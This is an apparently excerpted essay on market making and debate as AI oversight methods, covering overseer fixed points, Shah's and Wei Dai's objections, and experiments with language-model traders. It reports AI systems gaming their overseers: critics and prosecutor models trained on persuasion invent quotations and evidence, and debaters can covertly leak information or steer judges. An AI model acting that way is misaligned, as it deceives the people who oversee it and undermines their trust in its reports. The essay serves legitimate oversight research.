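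*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one of these claims and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check. The estimator's job is a little like M's, since it states probabilities and the other model earns a reward by showing that they are wrong.

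For example, suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being wrong. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens at the next level, it is off by only 1 percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding an error that it can't find itself. Formally, an estimator that uses somewhat more computation than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low.

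Honest provers pay for this protection, because the estimator can also defeat a sound argument by doubting many of its parts slightly. The guarantee that an honest prover wins holds only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a few flawed studies won't change what the majority found. But if a proof has 100 steps that all have to hold, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole proof has a 63% chance of failing. (The original version defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which a version from July 2026 corrects.)

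When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but it leaves the overseer without an answer. The proof also assumes that the human's answer at the last step is correct. If people reliably get certain small questions wrong, a dishonest prover could steer the argument toward one of those questions, and the estimator would lose by answering it correctly.

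## Whether the price comes to rest on truth or on what persuades

Suppose Adv has made every argument and reply it can find, and M's price has stopped moving. That price depends on what persuades the overseer, because her verdict settles the market.

To define that place exactly, write *v*(*T*) for the verdict she would give if she read the transcript *T* and then stopped, and *T* + *x* for the same transcript with the argument *x* added. A price *p* is a fixed point if, for some transcript *T*,

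*v*(*T*) = *p*, and *v*(*T* + *x*) = *p* for every argument *x* that Adv could write next.

(In practice, we would allow small movements.) An accurate M would output *p* at that point, and Adv couldn't earn anything by writing more. The definition depends on the overseer and the arguments Adv can produce, not on whether *p* is right.

So *p* might be the truth, the overseer's reflective equilibrium (the view she would hold after considering every relevant argument), or only the verdict that Adv can't argue her out of. A small example gives a different number for each, though the last is easily mistaken for the first.

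### One false claim and three overseers

A town asks whether its new water plant causes cancer. It doesn't. Adv has two arguments, both true:

- *The misleading argument.* The town's cancer rate doubled in the five years after the plant opened.
- *The rebuttal.* A large retirement village opened in the same year, and the rate within each age group hasn't changed.

Three possible overseers, Anna, Nora and Clara, all start at 0.30, and the misleading argument moves each to 0.80. Anna understands the rebuttal and drops to 0.10, about as low as the evidence allows. Nora has never compared rates within age groups, and the rebuttal sounds like an excuse to her. Clara understands both arguments but believes whichever she read last, even if she has read it before.

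| Overseer | After the misleading argument | After the rebuttal | After the misleading argument again | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nora | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Clara | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | None |

The payments are the same in every row, so only the overseer makes the difference.

In Nora's case, the three readings of *p* give different values. The true answer is no, or 0. After a course in statistics she would presumably agree with Anna, which puts her reflective equilibrium at 0.10. But Adv can't teach her one, so the price rests at 0.80.

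The price never settles with Clara, because the next message can always reverse her verdict. M still has to output a forecast, and the right one depends on the stopping rule. M should forecast 0.10 if the loop always ends on a rebuttal and 0.80 if it always ends on the misleading argument. If the two endings are equally likely, M's expected loss is lowest at the average, 0.45, even though Clara never gives that verdict.

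Adv's rewards push toward that even split. As with the boast about the passed tests, Adv earns a larger reward for the ending M rates less likely, so the two rewards are equal only when M's opening price is 0.45. That price could then look steady over thousands of training runs, although no single verdict comes near it.

Real judges can respond to the same procedure in opposite ways too. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. (The fall is small enough that it could be chance.)

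### From a stable price to a true one

The argument that a stable price must be true seems to need four premises:

1. M's price matches the verdict the overseer would give.
2. If some argument would move her, Adv finds it and uses it.
3. Whenever her verdict is wrong, some argument available to Adv would move it.
4. Whenever her verdict is right, no argument available to Adv would move it.

Suppose the price has come to rest on a wrong answer. By the third premise, some argument would move the overseer. By the second, Adv would have used it, and by the first, the price would have moved. But the price is at rest, so the answer can't be wrong. This reasoning doesn't use the fourth premise, but without that premise the price might never come to rest, in which case the guarantee would never apply.

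Training can help make the first two premises true. The second is hard to satisfy, because sometimes neither model can find the flaw in a long argument, as Barnes and Christiano saw in their debates about physics. The other two premises are about the person, and improving the models won't make them true. The third is false for Nora, and the fourth is false for Clara.

Panels of judges who discussed their answers provide some evidence against the fourth. In panels whose members were alike, Carro and colleagues found that outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up more often than outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected themselves. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so it may reflect the makeup of the group more than a general weakness of true answers.

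### Hubinger's case that this beats debate

In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger expects this fixed point to be at least as good as a debate's, because it isn't limited to the two most convincing positions.

Market making's advantage over debate matters most for open questions. Suppose an engineer asks why a footbridge sways, and the most convincing explanations are wind and foot traffic, but the real cause is a worn bearing. Two debaters who want to win might argue for wind and foot traffic and never mention the bearing. In market making, Adv can bring up the bearing in any round where doing so would move the price. The advantage is smaller on a yes-or-no question because there are only two sides to argue.

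A wider search also turns up more bad arguments. If a fourth explanation is false but more convincing than the bearing, Adv will find that too. Searching more widely helps an overseer who can tell the true explanation from the false one once she has heard everything, but it can hurt an overseer who can't.

Hubinger acknowledged that even if training worked and M reported exactly what the overseer would conclude, the answer might not be good, because false arguments might still persuade the overseer after every counterargument. He thought the equilibrium was probably better than debate's but didn't believe this very strongly.

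Rohin Shah thought debate had the advantage because it requires less of the judge. She only has to recognize which of two arguments is better, whereas Hubinger's overseer has to reach the right conclusion herself from the arguments she sees. Shah drew an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. He likened market making to the class NP, where a limited checker can confirm a "yes" answer once somebody supplies a short proof. Because two opponents in a debate can settle a huge argument by following one disputed branch, he likened debate to PSPACE, which researchers believe is a larger class. On this view, if no proof is short enough for the overseer to check, the market price settles on whatever she guesses without one.

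Hubinger gets around this by letting Adv quote M's answers to other questions, but quoting can create more than one fixed point. In an example of Shah's, Adv defends the claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting M's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, then defends that answer by quoting M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. The example stands in for equations so long that the overseer can check the rearranging but not the arithmetic. If Adv had nothing else to quote, the price could rest on this pair of errors as firmly as on the right answers. Shah allowed that this might not matter in practice, because there are usually many ways to argue for the truth and they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Hubinger said of a related scheme that where several fixed points exist, whatever selects one of them could have a lot of power over the result.

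### A price that keeps moving

Shah also doubted that the price would stabilize. No price is stable if, for every answer, Adv can say something that would lead the overseer to a different one, even when the first answer was true. Shah thought this was likely.

His example doesn't depend on rhetoric or confusion. Suppose a machine has flipped 1,000 coins, and the question is how many landed heads. M and Adv can see all the coins. The overseer sees only the ones Adv shows her, one per argument, and counts half a head for each coin she hasn't seen, so her estimate starts at 500. Seeing one head raises it to 500.5, and seeing one tail lowers it to 499.5.

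In Shah's example, Adv reveals coins at random. Each coin moves the overseer's estimate by 0.5 and M's forecast by nearly as much, so Adv earns about 0.5 per round. If M's forecast were the true total from the start and never changed, Adv would earn nothing.

The truth has little effect on the price here. Suppose 520 coins landed heads and the loop runs for ten rounds. Even if Adv showed only heads, the overseer would end at 505, so 520 can't be the right forecast of her verdict. The price gets no closer to the truth if Adv picks coins to move it instead of picking at random. If M expects a head, a tail moves the price further, and vice versa, so Adv ends up showing heads and tails equally often. M's best opening forecast is then 500, and it would still be 500 if 900 coins had landed heads.

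If the loop were long enough to show every coin, Adv could reveal all 1,000 and the overseer would end at the true answer, 520. But M could then state 520 from the beginning, and Adv would earn nothing. Shah suggested that Adv could do better by choosing at random whether to reveal a coin or send nothing, so that M couldn't know what the overseer would see.

Hubinger replied that such an Adv isn't myopic in his sense, because it chooses its policy partly for the effect on how M has learned to predict. He wants Adv to take M as given and pick whichever argument moves M's prediction most right now. He compared this to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Shah's Adv resembles an agent that also considers how others would have predicted its choice. If M predicts 520 whatever happens, an Adv of Hubinger's kind gains nothing by randomizing.

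Shah asked how anyone would train an Adv like that. Hubinger pointed to step-by-step rewards and checks for myopia, and granted that nobody knew whether they would be enough. Shah guessed that training wouldn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data. He thought one could prove that debate converges to the equilibrium, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. He said he might write some simple code to try the coin example.

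Hubinger's reply removes Adv's reason to randomize, but it doesn't give Adv a reason to keep revealing coins. Once M outputs 520 regardless, Adv earns nothing by revealing a coin or by sending a blank message. If Adv drifts toward blank messages, the overseer stays near 500, and training pulls M's price toward 500 as well. Revealing coins then earns Adv a reward again. So even with the right kind of myopia, training could circle around the truthful price without settling on it.

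### Questions that outlast the training

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what M would do with a question that takes the overseer far longer to settle than any question in its training. He imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. After more than three centuries, people are still unsure about parts of the answer, such as whether voting is rational and what stops harmful ideas from spreading under free speech.

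If the loop always runs for a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what the reader will believe after the last one. She would still be far from any equilibrium on the question about democracy. Wei Dai thought her answer might be essentially random, depending on her background beliefs, knowledge and psychology. This would do less harm if she kept her answer close to 0.5 until she had thought everything through, but he noted that most people find that hard.

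The alternative, which Hubinger said he had in mind, is to run the loop until the price converges and discard any question that takes too long. This gives every training question a settled answer, but it doesn't determine what M will do with the discarded questions. If every training question settles within 50 rounds, a version of M that forecasts the settled verdict and one that forecasts the verdict at round 50 would have identical losses throughout training. They would differ on the 1690 question, where the reader might be convinced at round 50 by a good argument for absolute monarchy.

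Hubinger said he couldn't predict which version training would produce, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows. He guessed that if M did report the overseer's verdict after some number of steps, it would use something like an average over random stopping points, with later ones exponentially less likely. With that weighting, if the average stopping point is round 50 and the question takes 1,000 rounds to settle, the settled verdict gets a weight of about two in a billion.

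Wei Dai's underlying worry was about decisions that can't wait, such as whether to support a proposed system of government based on AI. Hubinger agreed this deserved serious thought. He wanted people to avoid irreversible decisions while they were still working things out, but admitted that this might not be possible.

### A good answer to some other question

In the cases so far, the overseer has at least been trying to answer the question. Joe Collman (2021) argued in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that a judge who cares about consequences may stop trying.

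In Collman's example, the question is what 2 + 2 equals, and Alice answers 4. Bob instead describes something people could do immediately to make a global catastrophe less likely, and tells the judge that choosing his answer would be best for the world. A commenter objected that the judge can use Bob's plan whichever answer she picks, so she may as well pick 4. Collman replied that her choice is also a training signal, and that Bob can persuade her to reward him so that the system produces more plans like his. Similarly, if someone in a burning building asked when to have lunch, few people would reward an adviser who suggested one o'clock over one who mentioned the fire.

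Nobody has deceived the judge here, and she may even be choosing correctly. Collman worries more that developers will find it harder to spot when a debater has manipulated the judge. If a well-behaved system sometimes ignores the question, doing so is no longer a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

Collman says the argument also covers systems that predict human approval, and M is close to being one. The argument seems to apply fully to the open-ended version of market making. There, M predicts the text of the overseer's answer, and Adv's reward depends on how badly M's old forecast fits its new one, so Adv earns an especially large reward from an answer to which M had given almost no probability. This can work even if Adv doesn't care about the future, as long as it has an argument about the future that persuades someone who does.

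Collman thinks restricting answers to yes or no would remove the problem in practice, though not in theory. But Hubinger's overseer gives a probability, which leaves her more room to give an answer she doesn't believe. Suppose she believes there is a 5% chance that a dam will fail this winter, and Adv argues that officials ignore any figure below 50%. She might answer 60% because she thinks that would save lives. M then learns to predict that answer, even though she still believes the chance is 5%. Someone who later asks M about a similar dam will mistake its 60% for a forecast.

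An AI can influence the overseer even when her verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater usually has several honest ways to win and can choose among them for some other purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater has to report a series of probabilities, each accurate to within a tolerance. By adjusting each report slightly, it can reveal information about an unrelated hidden fact and still win, and the amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In market making, the overseer would carry what she learned this way into her next verdict. But this requires an Adv with some goal beyond its present reward, which a truly myopic Adv doesn't have.

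### When truth wins in a simple model of debate

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) asked when the most persuasive answer in a debate is also the most accurate. In their simplest model, the world is a long list of features, and the right answer depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* each. They never lie, because the judge could check. The judge starts with accurate expectations and updates them by Bayes' rule, but she ignores that the debaters chose what to show her. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

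If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the judge reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose each debater has ten turns and a bridge is safe only if all eleven of its cables are sound. All eleven are sound, but the honest debater can show only ten, and the other spends every turn on irrelevant details. If the judge thinks sound cables are rare, she will still conclude that the bridge is unsafe.

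A dishonest debater can also stall. For example, it can reveal an unlikely problem that only an equally unlikely fix would cancel out. The fix exists, but the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal it, or several turns if the fix has many parts.

The most awkward questions are those where any single feature can reverse the answer. Suppose the judge has to say whether the product of eleven numbers is positive or negative, and each turn reveals the sign of one number. If plus and minus are equally likely, she stays at 50% until she has seen every sign. If only one number in a thousand is negative, she starts almost sure the product is positive. The first minus sign makes her 99% sure it is negative, and a second makes her almost sure it is positive again. Her reasoning is perfect, but she behaves like Clara until she has seen every sign.

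The result that truth wins given enough turns doesn't carry over to market making as it stands. In a debate with eleven turns each, a debater with the right answer will reveal all eleven signs, because the last one wins the debate. A myopic Adv has no incentive to start, because when plus and minus are equally likely, revealing any one sign leaves the overseer at 50%. The price is therefore at a fixed point before Adv has written anything. The loop would stop there, with M answering 50% to a question that eleven short facts would settle. Adv can avoid this only by putting all eleven signs in one message, if a message can hold that many.

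The failures carry over from debate to market making more easily. After ten messages about eleven cables, Hubinger's overseer is as badly informed as the debate judge. Adv can also waste rounds without an opponent, since it is rewarded for raising an unlikely problem and may be rewarded again for revealing the fix.

Kovařík and Carey also describe a more favorable case, in which each piece of evidence is independent and the pros and cons simply add up. Each debater shows its strongest evidence, the order doesn't matter, and the judge's error depends only on the evidence left unshown. Market making should also do reasonably well on such questions, provided the loop runs until Adv has little strong evidence left on either side.

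They also suggest a test for debates. If swapping the speaking order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Developers of a market-making scheme could run nearly the same test by showing similar overseers the same arguments in different orders. Clara would give 0.10 in one order and 0.80 in the other, so at least one of her verdicts is off by 0.35 or more, whatever the right answer is. Nora would pass the test because she gives 0.80 in either order.

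Theorists have kept looking for debate rules with firmer guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which a debater's strategy is best whatever the opponent does. The result seems hard to carry over to market making, where a single Adv argues both sides.

### Conditions on the overseer

For the price to come to rest on the truth, even with an accurate M and a capable Adv, the overseer would have to meet several conditions:

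- For every wrong verdict she might reach, Adv can write a single message that she understands and that changes her mind.
- Once she has the right verdict, nothing Adv can write moves her away from it, including arguments she has read before.
- She gets there in the rounds available, and M has learned from questions that take about as long.
- She reports what she believes about the question, even when another answer would do more good.

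The experiments on rhetoric and bias suggest ordinary readers often fail the first two. Supporters of debate have similar concerns about its judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that both the institute's outline of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger shows that an overseer could meet the conditions in theory. His hypothetical overseer decides in advance which forms of argument she will consider and ignores the rest. For a long calculation, she accepts an argument only if it shows her one step that she can check and quotes M's answer to the problem that remains after that step. At the last step no problem remains, so she can check the answer directly. M therefore has to be right about the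 last step, then about the one before it, and so on back to the original question, so the correct prices are the only ones on which the market can settle.

The proofs assume that M is perfectly optimal. A commenter objected that no physical machine could solve all the problems the proofs cover, so they don't establish the safety of any machine people could build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum. The bigger practical difficulty is finding the simpler questions. A calculation has a next step, but it isn't clear what that would be for the 1690 reader. Hubinger believed that an overseer could, at least in theory, find such questions for anything a computer can work out. Shah compared that to saying a person could, in theory, write down a reward that captures everything she wants.

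An overseer who ignores most arguments will also tend to have a steady price, whether or not she ignores the right ones. If Nora had refused to read the rebuttal, the price would still have come to rest at 0.80, and Adv would have run out of profitable arguments just as it did with Anna. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to check whether the overseer can follow the rebuttal, which is hard for anyone who can't follow it themselves.

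## Tests of market making with language models

Experiments could show how often real overseers meet these conditions, but the published tests of market making have had no overseer in them.

The earliest test was a course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), which used openly available language models as the agents in Hubinger's loop. Holmes had not yet added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to its reward, so neither M nor Adv could learn from how a forecast or an argument turned out. The project won a prize on the course, but it showed only that existing models can play these roles, and Holmes acknowledged that it fell short of evaluating the proposal.

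### One model in both roles

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Brendan Gho and colleagues ran complete market-making loops with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. (They credit both the idea and Hubinger's post, *AI safety via market making*, to Holmes.) Each model played both M and the trader. M began with a claim, its reasons and a number between 0 and 1. The trader read these and wrote one sentence meant to move the number as far as possible, up or down. M then judged the question again after seeing the trader's arguments. The loop ended after M's tenth judgment, or sooner if M's last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other.

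That is a loose test of whether a price has settled. A price that goes from 0.42 to 0.50 to 0.58 passes, even though it is still rising and M's answer has just changed from no to yes.

The researchers compared the accuracy of M's last judgment with that of its first on five sets of questions. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, Scruples contains everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge. The other two sets, on commonsense morality and justice, come from a collection called ETHICS. These are some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

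| Model | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | +13.7 | +12.0 | +14.7 | +11.3 | +18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +7.9 | +5.6 | +6.1 | +7.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | +1.6 | −1.2 | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama 8B | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −3.5 | +0.4 |
| Llama 70B | +17.0 | +4.3 | +1.2 | −1.4 | −1.6 |

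On TruthfulQA, the average gain was 2.74 points for the GPT models, 6.08 for Qwen and 5.00 for Llama. Nearly all of the Llama gain came from the 70B model; the other three Llama models gained about 1 point on average. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set.

Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, though debate sometimes improved more from its own starting point. They don't give debate scores for individual models or question sets, so readers can't easily tell how often either happened.

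### What a net gain can hide

All of these figures are net changes, so they don't show how often the trader's arguments moved M from a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose M gets 60 of 100 questions right at first. If the trader's arguments then correct 12 of the 40 wrong answers but talk M out of 7 of the 60 right ones, M finishes with 65 right, a gain of 5 points. A trader that corrected 5 wrong answers and overturned no right ones would have produced the same gain.

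*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) measures changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, dividing each count by the number of answers that could have changed that way. In the example, M changes 7 of 60 right answers to wrong ones, or about 12%, and corrects 12 of 40 wrong answers, or 30%.

With the same two rates, a stronger model would lose accuracy. If M had started with 90 right answers, it would correct 3 of the 10 wrong ones and lose 10 or 11 of the right ones. It would break even if it started with 72. Gho and colleagues found that mid-sized models tended to gain most, and they suggest that larger ones had less room to improve. But larger models also have more right answers to lose, which might help explain why some of them got worse.

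Changed answers are often wrong. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a panel of models revised labels on three datasets, and the revised labels were correct 54%, 50% and 30% of the time.

Some of the gain may come from giving M another chance to think, rather than from the trader's arguments. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o that each answered 4,900 exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, the researchers asked each one to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. The majority answer changed from wrong to right on 130 questions and from right to wrong on 75, which raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4%. Accuracy was the same when the copies read each other's reasoning instead, which corrected 107 answers and made 107 others wrong compared with reconsidering alone.

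Reconsidering can also lower accuracy. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model revise its own answers over three rounds, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. Without a control group of models that simply answered again, the market-making results could overstate or understate the trader's contribution.

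### Why these loops don't test settlement gaming

Even with separate counts, this would not test settlement gaming, because the market never settles. There is no overseer whose verdict M could predict, so its number is its own opinion of the question. The researchers used the known answers only to score M's numbers afterward. The trader was not rewarded for persuading M and did not learn from whether its arguments succeeded.

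The trader's prompt also told it to argue "without making up information", and Gho and colleagues write that their evaluations assume good faith from both sides. They acknowledge that a trader rewarded for moving the price might argue deceptively, but think that converging prices and M's scrutiny partly protect against this. Convergence does not protect against it if M is like Nora, whose verdict on the water plant settled at 0.80 on the basis of a false claim.

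The sample prompt in the paper shows how the pressure to mislead arises. The question is whether it was morally wrong of someone to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. M's answer is 0, which means full confidence that it was acceptable. The trader is allowed to support or refute M's answer, but the answer can't go below 0, so the trader can move it only by arguing that washing the dishes was immoral. Whenever M's initial answer is correct and fully confident, any argument that moves it is misleading.

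### Markets with malicious traders

Begin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, did study traders instructed to make the market fail. Ten copies of a Llama model each started with $100 and bet on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question was true. The researchers told the honest traders to find the truth and bet on it, and the malicious ones to find it and bet against it. For comparison, they ran debates in which the models exchanged arguments instead of placing bets.

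| Honest and malicious models | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

(One model answering alone got 70.2% right.)

These markets settle on the known answers, so they don't test whether a trader can persuade the overseer to move the settlement. A malicious trader can push the price the wrong way, but it can't change which answer pays, and if it loses its bet, it has less money for the next question. When the researchers made the malicious traders skip any bet where the true answer already cost more than 65 cents, accuracy with eight of them rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, because betting against a strong consensus is expensive, but the traders were following a rule they had been given.

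Adv would have the opposite incentive. If M's price is 0.95, Adv earns 0.85 for an argument that brings it down to 0.10, without having to put up any money. The debates are closer to market making in this respect, since the malicious models could use arguments to change the other models' answers.

The ten honest traders in the same study tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which by a standard formula makes them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This matters for using one model in both roles, because a trader that shares M's misconceptions is unlikely to correct them.

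*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes another such market, in which three models bet on whether six others would answer questions correctly. These bettors don't argue with anyone either, and the answers are known.

### What happens when persuasion earns a reward

A trader told to be honest may stop obeying that instruction once training rewards it for something else. Kenton and colleagues told the critic in their math debates to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but they rewarded it whenever the judge rejected a solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Critics that were told from the start to attack ended up behaving the same way. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was criticizing.

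Telling a model about a reward is also a poor substitute for training it on that reward. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling debating models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer didn't significantly reduce how often they abandoned correct answers.

The closest example of a trained Adv is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026). They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

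With a juror that started at 0.10, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterward. The trained prosecutor therefore left the juror at about 0.96 in favor of conviction, averaged over cases it hadn't trained on, so the strength of the evidence can't have made much difference. Claims of invented evidence rose from about one per case to more than six.

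Some of these inventions weren't deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutors whether their invented claims were true, prosecutors with more training said yes to the same claims more often. This is a problem for Hubinger's idea of questioning frozen copies of Adv, because questioning won't reveal that a claim is false if the copy believes it.

The experiment differs from market making in ways that probably made fabrication easier. The prosecutor always argued for conviction, and nobody argued for the defense. In market making, Adv could earn a reward by pointing out that a claim wasn't on the evidence list. The experiment also had no M, and the juror was a model instead of a human.

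Testing market making with model judges would be much cheaper than using people, but models seem to be poor substitutes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one marked and one unmarked, and asked eight models to play the person who had posted the opinion. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some unmarked replies may have gone unread, which would make the models look worse than they are. People responded more to replies that brought in something new, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post.

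A trader trained on a model judge might therefore learn to persuade models rather than people. The result also suggests that M would need a lot of training on an overseer's actual verdicts before it could predict them.

### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of market making that uses both a trained trader and human verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions market making as a related method but tests debate and single advisers. Other experiments already include much of what an adequate test would need.

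The researchers would have to know the answers, and the overseers would have to find the questions hard. Jones and colleagues first tried their 30 questions on 90 students, who got 47% right, so there was plenty of room for arguments to raise or lower accuracy. Each question should come with a fixed file of evidence, as in the Old Bailey cases, so that the researchers can identify anything Adv makes up. They must keep the answers out of the training and use them only to measure its effects.

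Each overseer would give a probability before reading any arguments and another at the end, and a proper scoring rule would determine her pay, much as Liu and colleagues paid their quiz takers for right answers. M would train on her final probabilities, and Adv would train on the movements in M's price. Because Adv's arguments can be tested on M, people needn't read all of them. They would still have to supply enough verdicts to keep M accurate, perhaps tens of thousands, judging by how the predictor in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments was trained.

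Some overseers should reconsider the question for the same length of time without reading any arguments. Others should read arguments that Adv produced before its training. Comparing this second group with overseers who read the trained Adv's arguments would show what training on the reward added.

For a question whose true answer *t* is 0 or 1, an overseer who goes from *v*₀ to *v*₁ has moved toward the truth by

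|*v*₀ − *t*| − |*v*₁ − *t*|

A move from 0.50 to 0.80 counts as +0.30 if the answer is yes and −0.30 if it is no. The researchers would total the positive and negative moves separately and track both sums during training. If both grew in size, Adv would be getting better at persuading people of right and wrong answers alike. If the positive sum grew while the negative one shrank, that would support Hubinger's hope that rebuttals make misleading arguments unprofitable.

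Adv's reward can't replace these totals, because it should shrink as M gets better at predicting verdicts, even if the overseers are still being misled. The researchers should also compare M's opening prices with the true answers, since M is the model people would go on to use.

The number of people required is large but not impractical. If the untrained Adv talks overseers out of 6% of their correct answers and the trained Adv out of 12%, each group needs about 350 initially correct answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If overseers start out right about half the time, each group needs around 700 verdicts, or more if each person answers several questions.

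These measures would still miss bad arguments that happen to lead to the right answer, such as the invented rule about large updates. To catch them, the researchers could show each overseer the whole evidence file after her verdict, point out any false claims, and ask which arguments she would still accept.

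## Settlement rules meant to make persuasion pay less

Rewarding contributions in hindsight and questioning frozen copies of Adv both make lying riskier, but they still use the overseer's final belief as the standard. Designers could instead restrict which arguments she considers, or settle the market on something other than her verdict.

### Arguments the overseer can check

Hubinger's hypothetical overseer, who accepts only certain forms of argument, first appeared in his reply to Shah's example of a long list of numbers, which she can add only two at a time. She ignores everything Adv writes except arguments of these two forms:

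- The sum of a list containing one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is *c*, because M's most likely answers for its two halves are *a* and *b*, and *a* + *b* = *c*.

Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7, and M answers 20. If M gives 8 for the first half and 9 for the second, Adv can quote both answers. The overseer checks that 8 + 9 = 17, and the price moves from 20 to 17.

M might also be wrong about a half. If it gives 10 for the list 3, 5, Adv can correct it by quoting M's answers for 3 alone and 5 alone. If M is wrong about a single number, the overseer can look at the number. So Adv can always correct the smallest mistake, and the only prices it can't move are the right ones, which are 8 and 9 for the halves and 17 for the whole list. The same reasoning, known as strong induction, works for a list of any length. Once M has learned these prices, it gives 17 without any arguments.

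Under this rule, Adv gains nothing from claiming that it drew two large numbers at random, because the overseer ignores arguments of that form. The rule works because she can check each step and each step relies only on answers about shorter lists.

Without the second condition, wrong answers can support each other, as 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8 do in Shah's circular example. The same could happen with the list if the overseer also accepted subtraction. Suppose M gives 9 for the second half, but wrongly gives 10 for the first half and 19 for the total. Adding 10 and 9 supports the wrong total, and subtracting 9 from 19 supports the wrong answer for the first half.

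A commenter replied that the circle breaks if the overseer finds the forward calculation, here 3 + 5 = 8, more convincing. The commenter expected correct answers to spread during training from simple questions to harder ones, especially if the overseer knows that a partly trained M is more reliable on the simple ones. Shah still thought debate handled circles better. A debate transcript shows a whole path of claims, so an opponent can point out when the path returns to where it started.

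Shah had also worried that M's early mistakes would spoil the training, and another commenter noted that such mistakes become more likely as lists get longer. Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so if M has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 36% chance of getting them all right. Hubinger suggested sometimes running the training procedure on the smaller questions too, to correct M where the errors begin.

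As Shah pointed out, few questions outside arithmetic split so neatly. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a new law would do more harm than good. Adv could split this into the law's effects on wages and on rents, and leave out its main harm. So although the rule removes the profit from persuasion for sums, Adv could still profit here by persuading the overseer to accept the wrong split.

### Settling on the evidence

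*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that can settle without anyone's verdict. In its main example, traders bet on which language model is better at some task. They can also submit evidence, in this case test questions with their answers. The market closes when it has collected a set number of questions, *K*, and each model's score is the share it gets right.

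The market then picks the winner at random, with better odds for the model with the higher score. If two models have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ))

where τ, called the temperature, sets how much chance matters.

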